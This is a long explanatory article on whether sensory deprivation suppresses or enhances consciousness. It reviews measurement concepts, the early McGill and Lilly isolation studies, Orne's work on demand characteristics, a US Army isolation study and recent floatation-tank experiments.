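# Sensory deprivation and consciousness: evidence from floatation tanks, Ganzfeld experiments, meditation and isolated brains

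## What could it mean for sensory deprivation to suppress or enhance consciousness?

Sensory deprivation means reducing the stimulation that reaches the senses. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the 1950s, using dark soundproof rooms and tanks of warm salt water. A related method uses goggles that let in light but no shapes. Contemplative traditions created some of the same conditions much earlier, with caves, closed eyes and silence. Illness and surgery can reduce sensory input further than any laboratory method, and occasionally leave all or part of a brain with almost none.

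Under sensory deprivation, some people fall asleep, some see faces and landscapes, and others describe an alert calm with almost no content. We can't say whether consciousness increased or decreased in each case until we specify which feature of consciousness we mean.

### Arousal, content and connection

Arousal is how awake the brain is. Systems deep in the brain, in the brainstem, hypothalamus and thalamus, largely maintain it. Content is whatever a person is conscious of at a given moment, such as a sound, a thought or a feeling of boredom. Arousal and content usually rise and fall together, but they can differ during sleep. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* gives the standard contrast. When people wake from non-REM sleep with nothing to report, both were probably low. In REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements, arousal is low but experience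 can be rich.

Connection is a separate matter. *Foundations of Human Consciousness* defines a connected state as one in which incoming sensory information modulates what a person experiences. In a disconnected state, experience, if there is any, comes almost entirely from within. Dreaming is therefore disconnected consciousness, while dreamless sleep is disconnected and unconscious. Someone lying on a sofa with closed eyes, thinking about dinner, is in quiet wakefulness. They are occupied mostly with their thoughts but are still connected, because they would hear the doorbell.

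Sensory deprivation differs from the disconnection that occurs in dreaming, when sounds and touches still reach the ears and skin but the brain blocks them. *Cerebral characterization of sensory gating in disconnected dreaming states during propofol anesthesia* places the block somewhere in the pathways between the thalamus and the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, attribute it to changes in neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that sets how excitable brain cells are. In a dark tank, the pathways stay open but carry little. A floater who dozes off and starts to dream goes from connected to disconnected consciousness without any change in the tank. An observer might not notice, because a motionless floater may be asleep, dreaming or awake.

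### What each method takes away

Exteroception is sensing the outside world, such as by sight, hearing or touch. Proprioception is sensing the body's position. Interoception is sensing the body's internal state, such as heartbeat and breathing. The common sensory deprivation methods reduce these three kinds of sensing by very different amounts.

| Method | Sight and hearing | Touch and body position | Heartbeat, breathing |
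|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, quiet room | Strongly reduced | Largely intact | Intact |
| Floatation tank | Strongly reduced | Reduced, because skin-warm salt water carries the body | Intact |
| Ganzfeld | Strong input without structure | Largely intact | Intact |
| Meditation | Input may be normal; attention turns away from it | Intact | Intact, and often the object of attention |

The Ganzfeld (German for "whole field") is a uniform visual field, typically red light, which researchers often combine with steady noise. It removes pattern, but Vaitl, Birbaumer and colleagues (2005) point out in *Psychobiology of Altered States of Consciousness* that it keeps the physical intensity of stimulation at medium to high levels. This is usually called perceptual deprivation, while sensory deprivation proper reduces the amount of stimulation. If both produce the same effect, loss of pattern is the more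 likely cause. An effect found only in floatation tanks would suggest that the cause is loss of input or something else about floating.

None of these methods stops interoceptive signals at their source. Even in the best available tank, a healthy person's brain still receives signals from the beating heart and moving lungs. Floatation results are therefore evidence about what happens when external input is greatly reduced, and only indirect evidence about what would happen with no input at all.

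### Senses of "suppress" and "enhance"

Suppressing consciousness could mean making someone drowsy, reducing the content of their experience until little is left, or cutting their experience off from their surroundings. "Enhance" is even vaguer. It can mean more vivid imagery, as when people see colours and scenes with their eyes closed. It can also mean more unusual experience, in which time seems to drag or vanish, or the edges of the body become hard to locate. Psychologists call a temporary change in the overall character of experience an altered state of consciousness. A meditation teacher is more likely to mean clearer awareness, in which a person is alert, steady and quick to notice what is going on, possibly with very little imagery. Some writers mean a higher overall level of consciousness, in the way that someone awake seems more conscious than someone under heavy sedation.

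A single session can enhance some aspects of consciousness while suppressing others. Vaitl and colleagues describe altered states along four dimensions: activation (readiness to act), awareness span (how much attention takes in at once), self-awareness, and sensory dynamics (how dulled or intense sensation is, including sensation without a stimulus). In their account of the Ganzfeld, awareness span is wide at first, the sense of self is intact and sensation is dulled. Later, hallucinatory images emerge while attention narrows and self-awareness fades or disappears. Activation is below normal throughout. Whether the later phase counts as enhanced or suppressed consciousness therefore depends on whether it is judged by imagery or by self-awareness. Vaitl and colleagues drew the four dimensions from reading many reports, without a statistical analysis, and they accept that other dimensions could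 be useful too.

### One level or several dimensions?

One state can have a higher overall level of consciousness than another only if conscious states fall on a single scale. Clinicians use such a scale, with coma at the bottom and alert wakefulness at the top. The minimally conscious state, in which a brain-injured patient shows slight and inconsistent signs of awareness, falls in between.

Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in 2016 against ranking states of consciousness on a single scale. As Páleník (2024) recounts in *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*, they proposed that overall states of consciousness differ along several dimensions, which fall into two families. One family concerns which contents can enter experience; a sedated person, for example, may perceive only fragments. The other concerns what a person can do with those contents, such as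 reporting them or acting on them. One state may therefore be higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others. In the psychedelic state, perception and imagination seem to become richer while attention and the will tend to suffer, so it makes little sense to ask whether that state is more or less conscious than ordinary waking.

Some clinical evidence supports the same view. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* reports that researchers cannot tie levels such as coma, sleep and wakefulness to a single neural mechanism, and that patients with disorders of consciousness differ from one another.

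This objection applies to only some comparisons, though, because states that differ on several dimensions can sometimes still be ranked. Páleník compares consciousness with health. If one person has higher cholesterol and another has higher blood pressure, who is healthier depends on how one weighs the two. But a person who is worse on every measure is less healthy under any weighting. *Whole-brain models to explore altered states of consciousness from the bottom up* (2020) similarly describes a partial ordering in which some pairs of states have no meaningful ranking. Jonkisz, Wierzchoń and Binder (2017), in *Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness*, argue that consciousness can be both graded and multidimensional.

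Others defend degrees of consciousness more directly. Lee and Mankowitz hold in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* that it makes sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others. Andrew Y. Lee argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that the answer depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, but that most theories imply degrees. Integrated information theory is the clearest example, because it equates the quantity of consciousness with a single number, Φ, which measures how far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its parts.

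For sensory deprivation, a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of states but not others, is probably enough. Alert wakefulness in a tank ranks above dreamless sleep in the same tank however we weigh the dimensions of consciousness. But we can't rank vivid Ganzfeld imagery with a faded sense of self against a clear-headed float with no imagery until we decide how much weight to give clarity relative to imagery, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle that.

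### Asking people

Most evidence about experience during deprivation comes from asking people afterwards. A widely applied instrument is the Altered States of Consciousness Questionnaire, which has 94 items; for each, the participant marks a point on a line from 0 to 100 percent. Ort, Smallridge and colleagues (2023), in *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, list its main scales:

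- oceanic boundlessness, a loosening of the boundary between self and world
- dreadful ego dissolution, its frightening counterpart
- visual restructuralization, or changes in what one sees
- auditory alterations
- vigilance reduction

A participant who merely became groggy scores points on the questionnaire for reduced vigilance. When the answers are scored on eleven narrower scales, one of them is for impaired cognition and control. In effect, the questionnaire measures several kinds of departure from ordinary waking, some of which are impairments.

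Ratings also have more ordinary problems. Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity*, note that each participant judges the strength of an experience by a personal standard, and that a rating given afterwards treats a changing session as uniform. Interviews recover more of the detail and the order of events, but they depend on memory and on the interviewer's questions. The reported rate of hallucination also depends on how the word is defined. In a 1967 isolation study that Vaitl and colleagues cite, 2 percent of participants perceived an outside stimulus that was not there, while 74 percent had visual experiences over which they kept some control. A participant who reports nothing may have had no experience or may have forgotten it.

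### Recording the brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers sort that activity into rhythms by frequency, such as theta (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second, or hertz) and alpha (8 to 12). These rhythms are hard to interpret. Alpha, for example, typically gets stronger when people close their eyes, so more alpha in a dark floatation tank may simply reflect the darkness rather than a change in consciousness.

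Slow waves are large EEG waves of about one cycle per second, typical of deep sleep and much anaesthesia. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, measure them as the power between 0.5 and 2 hertz. Clinicians treat an EEG full of slow waves as a sign that consciousness may be reduced. Colombo and colleagues add that slow waves do not necessarily mean that consciousness is completely lost, and that people can have experiences during deep sleep and deep sedation.

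The spectral exponent uses the whole spectrum instead of one band. EEG power falls as frequency rises, roughly as P(f) ∝ f^k, where k is a negative number. On a plot with both axes logarithmic, k is the slope of the line. Power at 10 hertz is a tenth of the power at 1 hertz when k = −1, and a hundredth when k = −2. (Some papers drop the minus sign, so a "higher" exponent means a steeper fall.) *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* reports a steeper fall in non-REM sleep and under the anaesthetic propofol than in waking. But *Modality-specific tracking of attention and sensory statistics* also links the exponent to attention and to the statistical make-up of sensory input. Tanks and Ganzfelds change both, so a shift in the exponent there need not reflect a change in the level of consciousness.

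Signal complexity, or signal diversity, is about how repetitive the activity is. Schartner and colleagues turn each channel of a recording into a string of 0s and 1s, writing 1 when the signal's amplitude is above its own average and 0 otherwise. A compression algorithm, Lempel-Ziv, then cuts the string from left to right into the shortest pieces that it has not met before. The count of pieces is the score. Take two strings of ten digits:

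- 0000000000 splits into 0, 00, 000, 0000, which is four pieces.
- 0100011011 splits into 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, which is six.

A string of ten zeros compresses well because "ten zeros" describes it completely. An irregular string has much less repetition for the algorithm to use. The difference grows with length. The algorithm splits 28 zeros into seven pieces, but it can split an irregular string of 28 digits into twelve. To put recordings on a common scale, Schartner and colleagues divide each score by the score of the same digits in random order. Random digits score near the top, so high complexity can reflect either rich organisation or noise.

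The perturbational complexity index is an attempt to deal with that. Researchers apply a magnetic pulse to one spot on the cortex, record the EEG response, mark where and when activity differs significantly from the pre-pulse baseline, and compress the resulting pattern. They use a pulse because similar spontaneous activity can occur with and without consciousness, as *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* explains. The score is high only if the response spreads and varies from place to place. According to *Segregated brain state during hypnosis*, the index runs from 0 to 1, and researchers generally take values below 0.31 to indicate unconsciousness.

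The scoping review *Dreaming during anaesthesia* summarises an experiment that used the index to compare three anaesthetics. Each drug left its six participants unresponsive. Under propofol, the brain's response stayed near the site of the pulse. Under xenon, it spread widely, but as one stereotyped wave. Both drugs gave low scores, and no participant in either group reported a dream on waking, though one in the xenon group had a vague impression. Under ketamine, the response was varied and widespread, the scores resembled those of wakefulness, and all six participants reported dreams. Slow-wave activity increased with all three drugs, so measuring it alone would not have distinguished ketamine from the other two.

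Six people per drug is a small sample, and the index also has practical limits. Ort and colleagues needed about seven minutes of pulses for each stimulation site, and they played white noise through participants' earphones to mask the clicks. This procedure is hard to combine with silence and would be even harder to use in the salt water of a floatation tank.

### High scores and high levels

Schartner and colleagues measured signal diversity in brain recordings from people on LSD, ketamine or psilocybin (the active substance in magic mushrooms). They found higher diversity than in normal wakefulness, most clearly for ketamine and LSD, but they advise caution about calling the psychedelic state a "higher" state of consciousness on this basis.

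Different measures of consciousness can give different results for the same session, as Ort and colleagues found when they tested 22 people on psilocybin and on placebo. On psilocybin, participants scored very high for an altered state, with increases on ten of the eleven questionnaire scales, including impaired cognition. Their signal diversity also rose while their eyes were closed. The perturbational complexity index, which has the best record of separating conscious from unconscious states, did not change significantly from its ordinary waking level at any of the three stimulation sites. Ort and colleagues infer that ongoing brain activity became more chaotic while the capacity for complex interaction between regions stayed the same.

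In their placebo sessions, closing the eyes lowered signal diversity, plausibly because alpha waves make the signal more repetitive. People who shut their eyes do not start to lose consciousness as people under propofol do. A floater in a dark tank would likely show a similar drop even while fully alert.

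## What did the early isolation experiments find?

The first laboratory experiments on sensory deprivation began in 1951 at McGill University in Montreal, under the psychologist Donald Hebb. Most of the brain measures described above did not exist yet, so the researchers relied mainly on participants' reports and test results. Healthy students saw things that were not there and had trouble thinking. Later experiments with better controls confirmed some of these effects but showed that people can report many of them without any deprivation.

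### The McGill experiments

Hebb's students Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first report in 1954. They paid 22 male college students $20 a day to lie on a bed and do nothing for as long as they were willing. According to *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966), the students wore frosted goggles and cardboard cuffs that reached past their fingertips, and heard only a fan. The goggles let in light but no shapes, so this was perceptual deprivation.

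In *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, a doctoral thesis from the same group, Doane (1955) proposed that normal perception depends on a continual supply of varied, patterned input, and that people may hallucinate without it. Doane pointed to people who had lost a source of such input. Most amputees still feel the missing limb, and some patients see faces or wallpaper-like designs when cataracts cloud their sight.

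The students reported hallucinations. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, one saw a huge set of false teeth drifting down a river on a raft. Another was shot at by a miniature rocket ship and felt the pellets hit his arm. Two students felt that they had a second body lying beside them on the bed. Some quit after one day, while others lasted six. The visions stopped as soon as a student left the room, but headaches, poor handwriting and difficulty studying sometimes continued for another 24 hours.

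The McGill group gave students seven tests before and after isolation, including arranging blocks, copying prose and drawing in a mirror. After 24 and 48 hours in isolation, the students also did mental arithmetic, number series and anagrams aloud. Myers and colleagues report that isolation impaired performance on both sets of tests, though less on the spoken set. Many of the tests given afterwards required good hand-eye coordination as well as clear thinking, so the greater impairment on that set may not reflect thinking alone.

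*The pathology of boredom* (Heron, 1957) listed impaired thinking, childish emotional reactions, disturbed vision, hallucinations and altered brain waves as effects of a monotonous environment. Several speakers at a Harvard symposium in 1958 compared isolation with LSD and mescaline, according to *Cognitive Test Performance Under LSD-25, Placebo and Isolation* (Goldberger, 1966). But none of the early studies had asked people who were not in isolation what they saw in the dark, so nobody knew how unusual the visions were.

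### Lilly's tank

Some scientists thought that the brain stays awake only because the senses keep stimulating it. If so, a person cut off from stimulation should fall asleep. John C. Lilly, a physician and neuroscientist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, built a water tank in 1954 to test this. *A systematic review of Flotation-Restricted Environmental Stimulation Therapy (REST)* describes the tank as the first of its kind. Lilly hung in the water, which was close to skin temperature, wearing a blacked-out mask that covered his head and let him breathe.

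In 1956, Lilly reported that he and one other person had spent up to about three hours in the water. At first they thought about the day's events. Then they grew restless and craved any stimulation, even the feel of water against their skin. Later they drifted into private fantasies, and eventually they saw images. They did not simply fall asleep, which counts against the idea that wakefulness needs a steady supply of outside stimulation. But this evidence is weak, since there were only two participants, one of them Lilly, and their bodies and masks still supplied some sensation.

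In the following decades Lilly took LSD and later ketamine, sometimes in the tank, and claimed to have been in contact with non-human intelligences. Both drugs strongly alter experience even outside a tank, so these claims don't show what water immersion does and should not count for or against his observations from the 1950s. Modern floatation tanks, which use salt water and no mask, are much more comfortable than his.

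The McGill rooms removed pattern from what people saw and heard, while Lilly's tank removed most light and sound. Samson (1966) concluded from the studies available that strong stimulation without pattern usually had more drastic effects than darkness and silence, though Lilly's immersion was an exception. That fits Doane's emphasis on pattern. But Samson also pointed out that people may simply be more used to the dark than to the diffuse light of frosted goggles.

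### Deprivation symptoms without deprivation

Martin Orne, a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania, noticed that hallucinations typically appeared about two-thirds of the way through an experiment, whether it lasted eight hours or three weeks (Orne, 1969, *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*). If monotony acted directly on the brain, the effects should depend on how many hours had passed, not on how many were left.

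Orne interviewed people who had taken part in isolation studies and found that they had known what behaviour the researchers expected. He and his colleagues then asked people who had never been isolated to guess how they would react. The guesses closely resembled the published findings.

In 1964 Orne and Karl Scheibe tested the idea directly. They treated ten participants as if the procedure ahead were dangerous (Orne, 1966, *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate*). They screened the participants for physical and emotional disorders and had them sign a liability release. A tray of syringes and emergency drugs stood in view, supposedly as reassurance. The researchers asked the participants to report anything strange they saw, heard or smelled, and showed them a red "panic button" that would get them out at once.

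Then they locked each participant in a well-lit room for four hours, with a comfortable chair, a desk, food, water and some optional addition problems. A control group spent the same four hours without the screening, the form or the button, and the researchers told them that they were controls for a sensory deprivation study. Afterwards the two groups differed at the 0.01 level of significance on tests of the kind used in deprivation research, in the direction that earlier researchers had attributed to deprivation.

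Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues in an experiment that let participants infer what the experimenter hopes to find. Participants who respond to these cues are rarely lying, because they have usually volunteered to help and use every available hint, often without noticing, to work out what a good participant would do. Orne concluded from the experiment that expectation can produce many of the reported effects, but he did not claim that deprivation has no effects of its own.

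Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991) closely repeated the study in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*, again with ten people in each group, but found no difference on any measure. By then sensory deprivation had a reputation for being relaxing, so a panic button may no longer have suggested that people go mad in isolation. That explanation would support Orne, because it means the effect depended on what people had heard. But with such small groups, either result could be partly luck.

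Drug researchers control for expectation by giving some patients an inactive pill. Nobody has found an equally convincing placebo for a dark tank, the Ganzfeld or meditation. Even with a good placebo, researchers may not be able to simply subtract the effect of expectation, because expectation may change how well the treatment itself works. Orne cites a trial in which the tranquilliser meprobamate outperformed a placebo when enthusiastic doctors prescribed it but not when sceptical ones did. Some effects of deprivation could likewise be real but appear only in people who expect them.

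Not all researchers applied this lesson. In a 2009 experiment, researchers gave participants a panic button, as Mind Hacks points out in *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009). After 15 minutes in a deprivation chamber, participants reported more hallucinations, paranoid thoughts and low mood, and those already prone to hallucinations reported much more perceptual distortion.

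### What people see in the dark

The Human Resources Research Office ran a much larger study under contract to the US Army. Between 1959 and 1961, Myers and colleagues found 401 soldiers willing to spend four days alone in a dark, soundproof room. They picked 176 at random to do so and kept an equal number living normally on the base as controls.

After two or three days, the researchers asked 35 of the isolated soldiers to spend 30 minutes describing anything they saw. At the same point, 37 controls who had been living normally lay down in the dark and did the same. A report counted only if the soldier's words showed that he was actually seeing something. The researchers graded the reports from 1, for shapeless light, to 4, for a whole scene.

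Eight men in each group reported no sensations. The rest reported between one and 98, and the two highest totals, 83 and 98, came from controls. One soldier saw yellow flowers with green leaves, then a dead tree. Each man's most complex report scored an average of 1.73 among the isolated soldiers and 1.64 among the controls, which is not a meaningful difference.

The results of a questionnaire given after isolation seemed to conflict with those of the 30-minute test. Among soldiers who had not taken the test, the isolated men averaged 2.18 on an eight-point scale of how often they had seen things in the dark, and the controls averaged 0.21. But the isolated men had spent days in the dark and the controls had not. Myers and colleagues concluded that this extra time explained the difference, and that isolation does not make people more likely to see things in any given half hour.

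Soldiers who came out of the Army's dark rooms did not see the warped surfaces that earlier researchers had reported. The early reports could have been exaggerated, or darkness could have different effects from the diffuse light in which the McGill students sat. The Army result therefore does not settle what happened at McGill.

Expectations also affect how much people report seeing. In a pilot study, the Army researchers put soldiers in the dark for ten minutes. They told some that seeing things was normal, and others that only psychiatric patients saw things. The first group reported more sensations, and more complex ones. The experiment could not show whether the instructions changed what the soldiers saw or only what they were willing to admit.

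The definition of a hallucination matters just as much. When the researchers asked another group to report whatever they were "imagining or picturing", the totals went up. The psychologist Marvin Zuckerman separated meaningless sensations, such as flashes and shapes, from meaningful ones, such as people and scenes. Peter Suedfeld, another psychologist, argued that true hallucinations, which a person takes for real, are rare in isolation. In the 1967 study described earlier, the rate was 2 percent under a strict definition and 74 percent under a loose one. The claim that "most people hallucinate in sensory deprivation" is therefore close to meaningless without a definition of hallucination.

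Some of the Army volunteers believed their visions were real. Several were sure that someone had projected pictures onto the walls, and others thought that a person was hiding in the room. Many could not tell whether they were awake or asleep. Vaitl and colleagues note that people who are falling asleep often see brief images of faces or landscapes, and sometimes experience them as real. In an Army experiment, half an hour of lying idle in the dark changed how complex the soldiers' reports were, but not if they did arithmetic for the last seven minutes to stay awake. At least some isolation imagery therefore probably comes from drowsiness, which is common during four days in bed.

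### Thinking, alertness and restlessness

The Army researchers gave five spoken tests after about 76 hours to find out whether isolation harms thinking. The isolated soldiers did worse than controls at listing words that began with a given letter and at repeatedly subtracting seven from 100. They did better at remembering strings of digits. The groups did about equally well on simple arithmetic and on problems about making change.

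Myers and colleagues summarised these results as some impairment on complex tasks and some improvement on simple ones, and later researchers often repeated this summary. It fits the results only loosely, because repeated subtraction is hardly more complex than working out how to make change, yet only performance on subtraction got worse. Among the 68 soldiers who took all five tests, the differences were in the same direction but no longer significant.

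The soldiers' own impressions were also a poor guide to their performance. Isolated men reported much more difficulty concentrating than controls did, but those who complained most tended to do best on the two tests that isolation impaired, which may have been because they were trying harder. When the isolated men came out, they scored clearly lower than controls on a paper-and-pencil test of hand-eye coordination. This suggests that clumsiness accounted for part of the mental decline reported at McGill.

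The alertness results were unexpected. After 72 hours, soldiers listened for a short tone that came twelve times, at intervals of two to six minutes, and released a lever as fast as they could when they heard it. The researchers tested some controls in the light and some in the dark. Responses that took longer than 0.4 seconds counted as slow.

| Group | Average slow responses, first six tones | Average slow responses, last six tones | Men who missed at least one tone |
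|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated for three days | 1.1 | 2.0 | 21% |
| Controls, tested in the light | 1.7 | 3.1 | 35% |
| Controls, tested in the dark | 2.9 | 3.8 | 65% |

Soldiers isolated in darkness for three days were more alert than anyone else tested, while ordinary soldiers became sluggish after about half an hour in the dark. This supports Lilly, because low arousal cannot explain how the isolated men behaved on the third day, even though nearly all of them slept a great deal on the first. However, twenty-two men had quit before this test, and the test itself may have roused the rest, since they were hearing a tone after three days of silence. John Zubek, who ran long isolation studies at the University of Manitoba, found the opposite for vision: people who had just come out of isolation were less vigilant. But he was testing a different sense, at a time when people are clumsy and easily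 distracted.

Boredom and restlessness are the best-supported effects. Sensors on the bed springs showed that the soldiers moved more each day, though they still moved less at night. Sixty-five of the 176 men asked to leave early, mostly because they were bored, restless and unable to sleep any longer. The men also had trouble judging time. When asked after four hours how long they had been inside, the men who later quit guessed nearly twice as long on average.

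The soldiers disliked isolation, but few found it terrifying. On a stress scale where "indifferent" scores 48 and "timid" scores 57, the isolated men averaged 50 to 52 and the controls about 24.

The men may have been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. To check, Myers and colleagues had 120 other soldiers spend half an hour in the rooms and predict how four days would feel. They predicted the general mood almost exactly, at 35.6 against an actual 37.8. On 23 more specific topics, such as dreams, anger and changes in the body, they got only five right and eight flatly wrong. Expectation could therefore explain the overall gloom, but it is less likely to explain the particular complaints, and even less likely to explain the bed sensor readings.

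None of this shows that lack of sensory input was the cause. The isolated men also had no company, cigarettes or proper meals, and they spent almost all their time lying down. The lack of conversation may have affected them more than the lack of light. *Responses to confinement* (Zuckerman, Persky and colleagues, 1968) therefore treated deprivation, social isolation, restricted movement and expectation as separate factors.

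### Volunteers and prisoners

Much of the early interest in this research came from the Korean War. *Manipulation of human behaviour* describes how writers linked the compliance of captured United Nations soldiers to laboratory findings on sensory deprivation, hypnosis, sleep loss and semi-starvation. The Army study seemed to support the link with sensory deprivation in one respect, because isolation made the less intelligent volunteers easier to sway with simple propaganda.

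The volunteers were in a different position from prisoners. They were healthy, had seen the rooms before agreeing, knew they would be out within four days, and could leave whenever they asked. Even so, one thing that bothered the men who quit was not knowing how much time was left. A prisoner may have no release date, and may be hungry, short of sleep and afraid of the person who controls the door.

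Orne argued that when expectations shape behaviour, results from one situation predict behaviour in another only if people expect similar things in both. A student with a panic button and a captive in a cell expect different things. The laboratory studies therefore probably understate the harm of forced isolation, and prisoners' accounts show little about what darkness and silence do by themselves.

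## How does floating in a dark, silent tank change experience?

According to *Exploring the acute cardiovascular effects of Floatation-REST*, Lilly and Glenn Perry replaced Lilly's original tank in the early 1970s with a shallow pool of water so salty that a person lying on their back floats without trying. Researchers call this floatation-REST (reduced environmental stimulation therapy).

Sessions typically last 35 to 90 minutes, and people mostly enjoy them. Many of the Army's isolated soldiers had asked to leave early, but in *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST*, anxious and depressed people assigned to a weekly one-hour float attended an average of 5.1 out of six sessions. Floaters typically describe feeling calm, losing track of time and finding it hard to tell where their body ends.

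### How the tank works

In *Induction of altered states of consciousness during Floatation-REST*, Hruby, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) used a floatation cabin in Freiburg, Germany. It held 1,100 litres of water and 550 kilograms of Epsom salt and was only 27 centimetres deep. Each feature of the cabin reduces a different signal.

The salt makes the water about 25 percent denser than fresh water, so roughly a third of the body stays above the surface. The muscles that normally work against gravity can go slack, and the brain receives fewer signals about effort and posture. The water also supports the body evenly, whereas a mattress presses on the heels, hips and shoulder blades. Floaters' inner ears still register which way is down, however, because floaters are not weightless as astronauts are.

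The water is at skin temperature, about 35 °C, and the air is nearly as warm. If one were much colder than the other, a floater would feel a line around the body where the water stopped. The humid air in the Freiburg cabin also slowed the evaporation that would otherwise cool wet skin. After a few minutes of lying still, the skin has little change in touch or temperature to detect.

Darkness and silence are simpler to produce. The floater switches off the light and wears earplugs. In Freiburg, the tank also stood on rubber springs that kept the building's vibrations from reaching the water. The floater could turn the light back on or press an alarm button at any time.

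### An hour in the tank and an hour on a waterbed

Lying in the dark for an hour may itself change how people feel. To find out what floating adds, Hruby and colleagues had 50 healthy adults spend 60 minutes in the tank and, on another day, 60 minutes on a waterbed in a dark, quiet room. Half were men and half were women, and their average age was about 30. Nearly all were new to floating, so everyone first tried both settings for half an hour. The researchers balanced the session order and asked people not to fall asleep during either session.

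The table gives the median for each measure. For anxiety and tension it shows the score before and after the session.

| Measure | Tank | Waterbed |
|---|---|---|
| Body boundaries (1 = faint, 7 = strong) | 3.5 | 5 |
| Lost sense of time (0 to 100) | 70 | 58 |
| How long the hour felt | 60 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Sleepiness during the session (0 to 100) | 54 | 65 |
| Anxiety (10 to 80) | 39, then 25 | 34, then 27 |
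| Tension (0 to 100) | 54, then 15 | 44.5, then 20 |

All six differences between the tank and the waterbed were statistically significant (for anxiety and tension, this means the difference in how far scores fell). The clearest difference was in body boundaries. Participants saw seven drawings of a human figure, with outlines ranging from faint to solid, and chose the one that matched how their body had felt. After floating, they typically chose a figure near the middle of the scale, so for most people the body's outline had weakened but not disappeared.

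The effect was stronger in people who scored high on absorption, the tendency to become engrossed in things such as music or a film. The volunteers as a group scored above the German norm (71.6 against about 60), and most practised yoga, meditation or something similar at least once a month. A more typical group might therefore report a weaker effect.

After floating, people's estimates of duration fell into two clusters, one well below 60 minutes and one well above, so the median of exactly 60 minutes does not indicate an accurate sense of time. On the waterbed, the estimates formed a single cluster around 50 minutes. Floating therefore seems to have made people's sense of duration less reliable without consistently shortening or lengthening it. In line with this, ratings of how fast time had passed did not differ significantly between the two settings.

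This result is weakened because the researchers told participants beforehand that the session would last 60 minutes, then asked afterwards how long the 60 minutes had felt. The answers therefore describe an impression of length, and some people who answered "60" may have repeated what they had been told.

Marc Wittmann, one of the researchers, has argued that the sense of time and the sense of the bodily self strengthen and weaken together because both depend on the insula, a region of the cortex that processes signals from inside the body. Both changed in the tank, on average, but there was almost no correlation (−0.07) between how much people's body boundaries faded and how much they lost track of time. With 50 people and one rating of each effect per person, the study could have missed a modest link, but it doesn't support the idea that a single process produces both effects.

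Floating also raised scores on two questionnaire scales of altered consciousness. People with weaker body boundaries scored higher on both, with correlations of about −0.42. These correlations are less informative than they sound, because one of the scales includes questions about changes in body and time perception, and an item about the boundary between oneself and the surroundings dissolving.

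### Is floating just drowsiness?

Drowsiness alone does not seem to explain how floating changes experience, although it can blur the sense of the body, distort time and produce images, and a warm, dark tank is a good place to doze. Hruby and colleagues found that the tank altered people's sense of body boundaries and time more than a waterbed did, even though the waterbed made them sleepier. Median sleepiness rose from 51 to 65 on the waterbed, but only from 53 to 54 in the tank.

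This is good evidence against the simplest version of the drowsiness explanation, with some reservations. A score of 54 out of 100 is a long way from wide awake. The researchers did not record EEG, to avoid disturbing the experience, so people may have dozed briefly without realising it. Floaters also showered before they filled in the questionnaires, which wakes people up and could have led them to remember the session as less sleepy than it was. However, the researchers excluded two people who had fallen asleep on the waterbed, and including them would probably have made the difference in sleepiness larger.

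The few recordings of brain activity during floating suggest more drowsiness than the questionnaires do. Dunham, McClain and Burger (2017), in *Comparison of Bispectral Index™ values during the flotation restricted environmental stimulation technique*, used a monitor that anaesthetists use to judge how deeply a patient is sedated. It turns EEG from the forehead into a number, and lower numbers generally mean deeper sedation or sleep. Dunham, the only participant, wore the monitor during two floats and averaged 84.3 and 82.3. From published studies, Dunham and colleagues calculated typical values of 96.6 for waking, 86.0 for stage I sleep (the drift between waking and sleep) and 66.2 for stage II (light but definite sleep).

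They concluded that floating and stage I sleep are probably similar states, but the readings are just as consistent with ordinary relaxation. In two other studies, people who followed relaxing guided imagery or watched calming videos reached an average low of 82.8. Dunham's reading also dropped to 83 only two minutes into the first session, and few people fall asleep that quickly. The index probably can't distinguish a relaxed floater from one who is falling asleep.

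Full sleep recordings can make that distinction better. Dunham and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Sakata and colleagues in which stage I and stage II sleep each took up about 40 percent of the time in the tank. If that were typical, floaters would be asleep for most of the session. But people who are free to nap may behave differently from people asked to stay awake, like the Freiburg volunteers.

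Drowsiness therefore probably affects what many floaters experience, and some of their reports may come from sleep. But drowsiness does not easily explain why the tank weakened people's sense of their body's boundaries more than a waterbed did, since people felt sleepier on the waterbed.

### Does losing body boundaries reduce anxiety?

Anxiety fell after both sessions, but it fell further after floating. Hruby and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of body boundaries. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into a part that works through some intermediate change and a part that does not. The analysis uses four numbers:

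- c is the total effect, or how much more anxiety fell after floating than after the waterbed.
- a is the effect of floating on body boundaries.
- b is the relationship between body boundaries and anxiety among people in the same setting.
- c′ is the direct effect, or what remains of c after allowing for body boundaries.

In a standard linear analysis, c = c′ + a × b. Hruby and colleagues report c = −3.72, c′ = −1.58, a = −1.23 and b = −3.72, with the same p-value for b as for c. These numbers can't all be right, because −1.58 + (−1.23 × −3.72) is about +3.00, not the reported −3.72. A positive c would mean that floating reduced anxiety less than the waterbed did.

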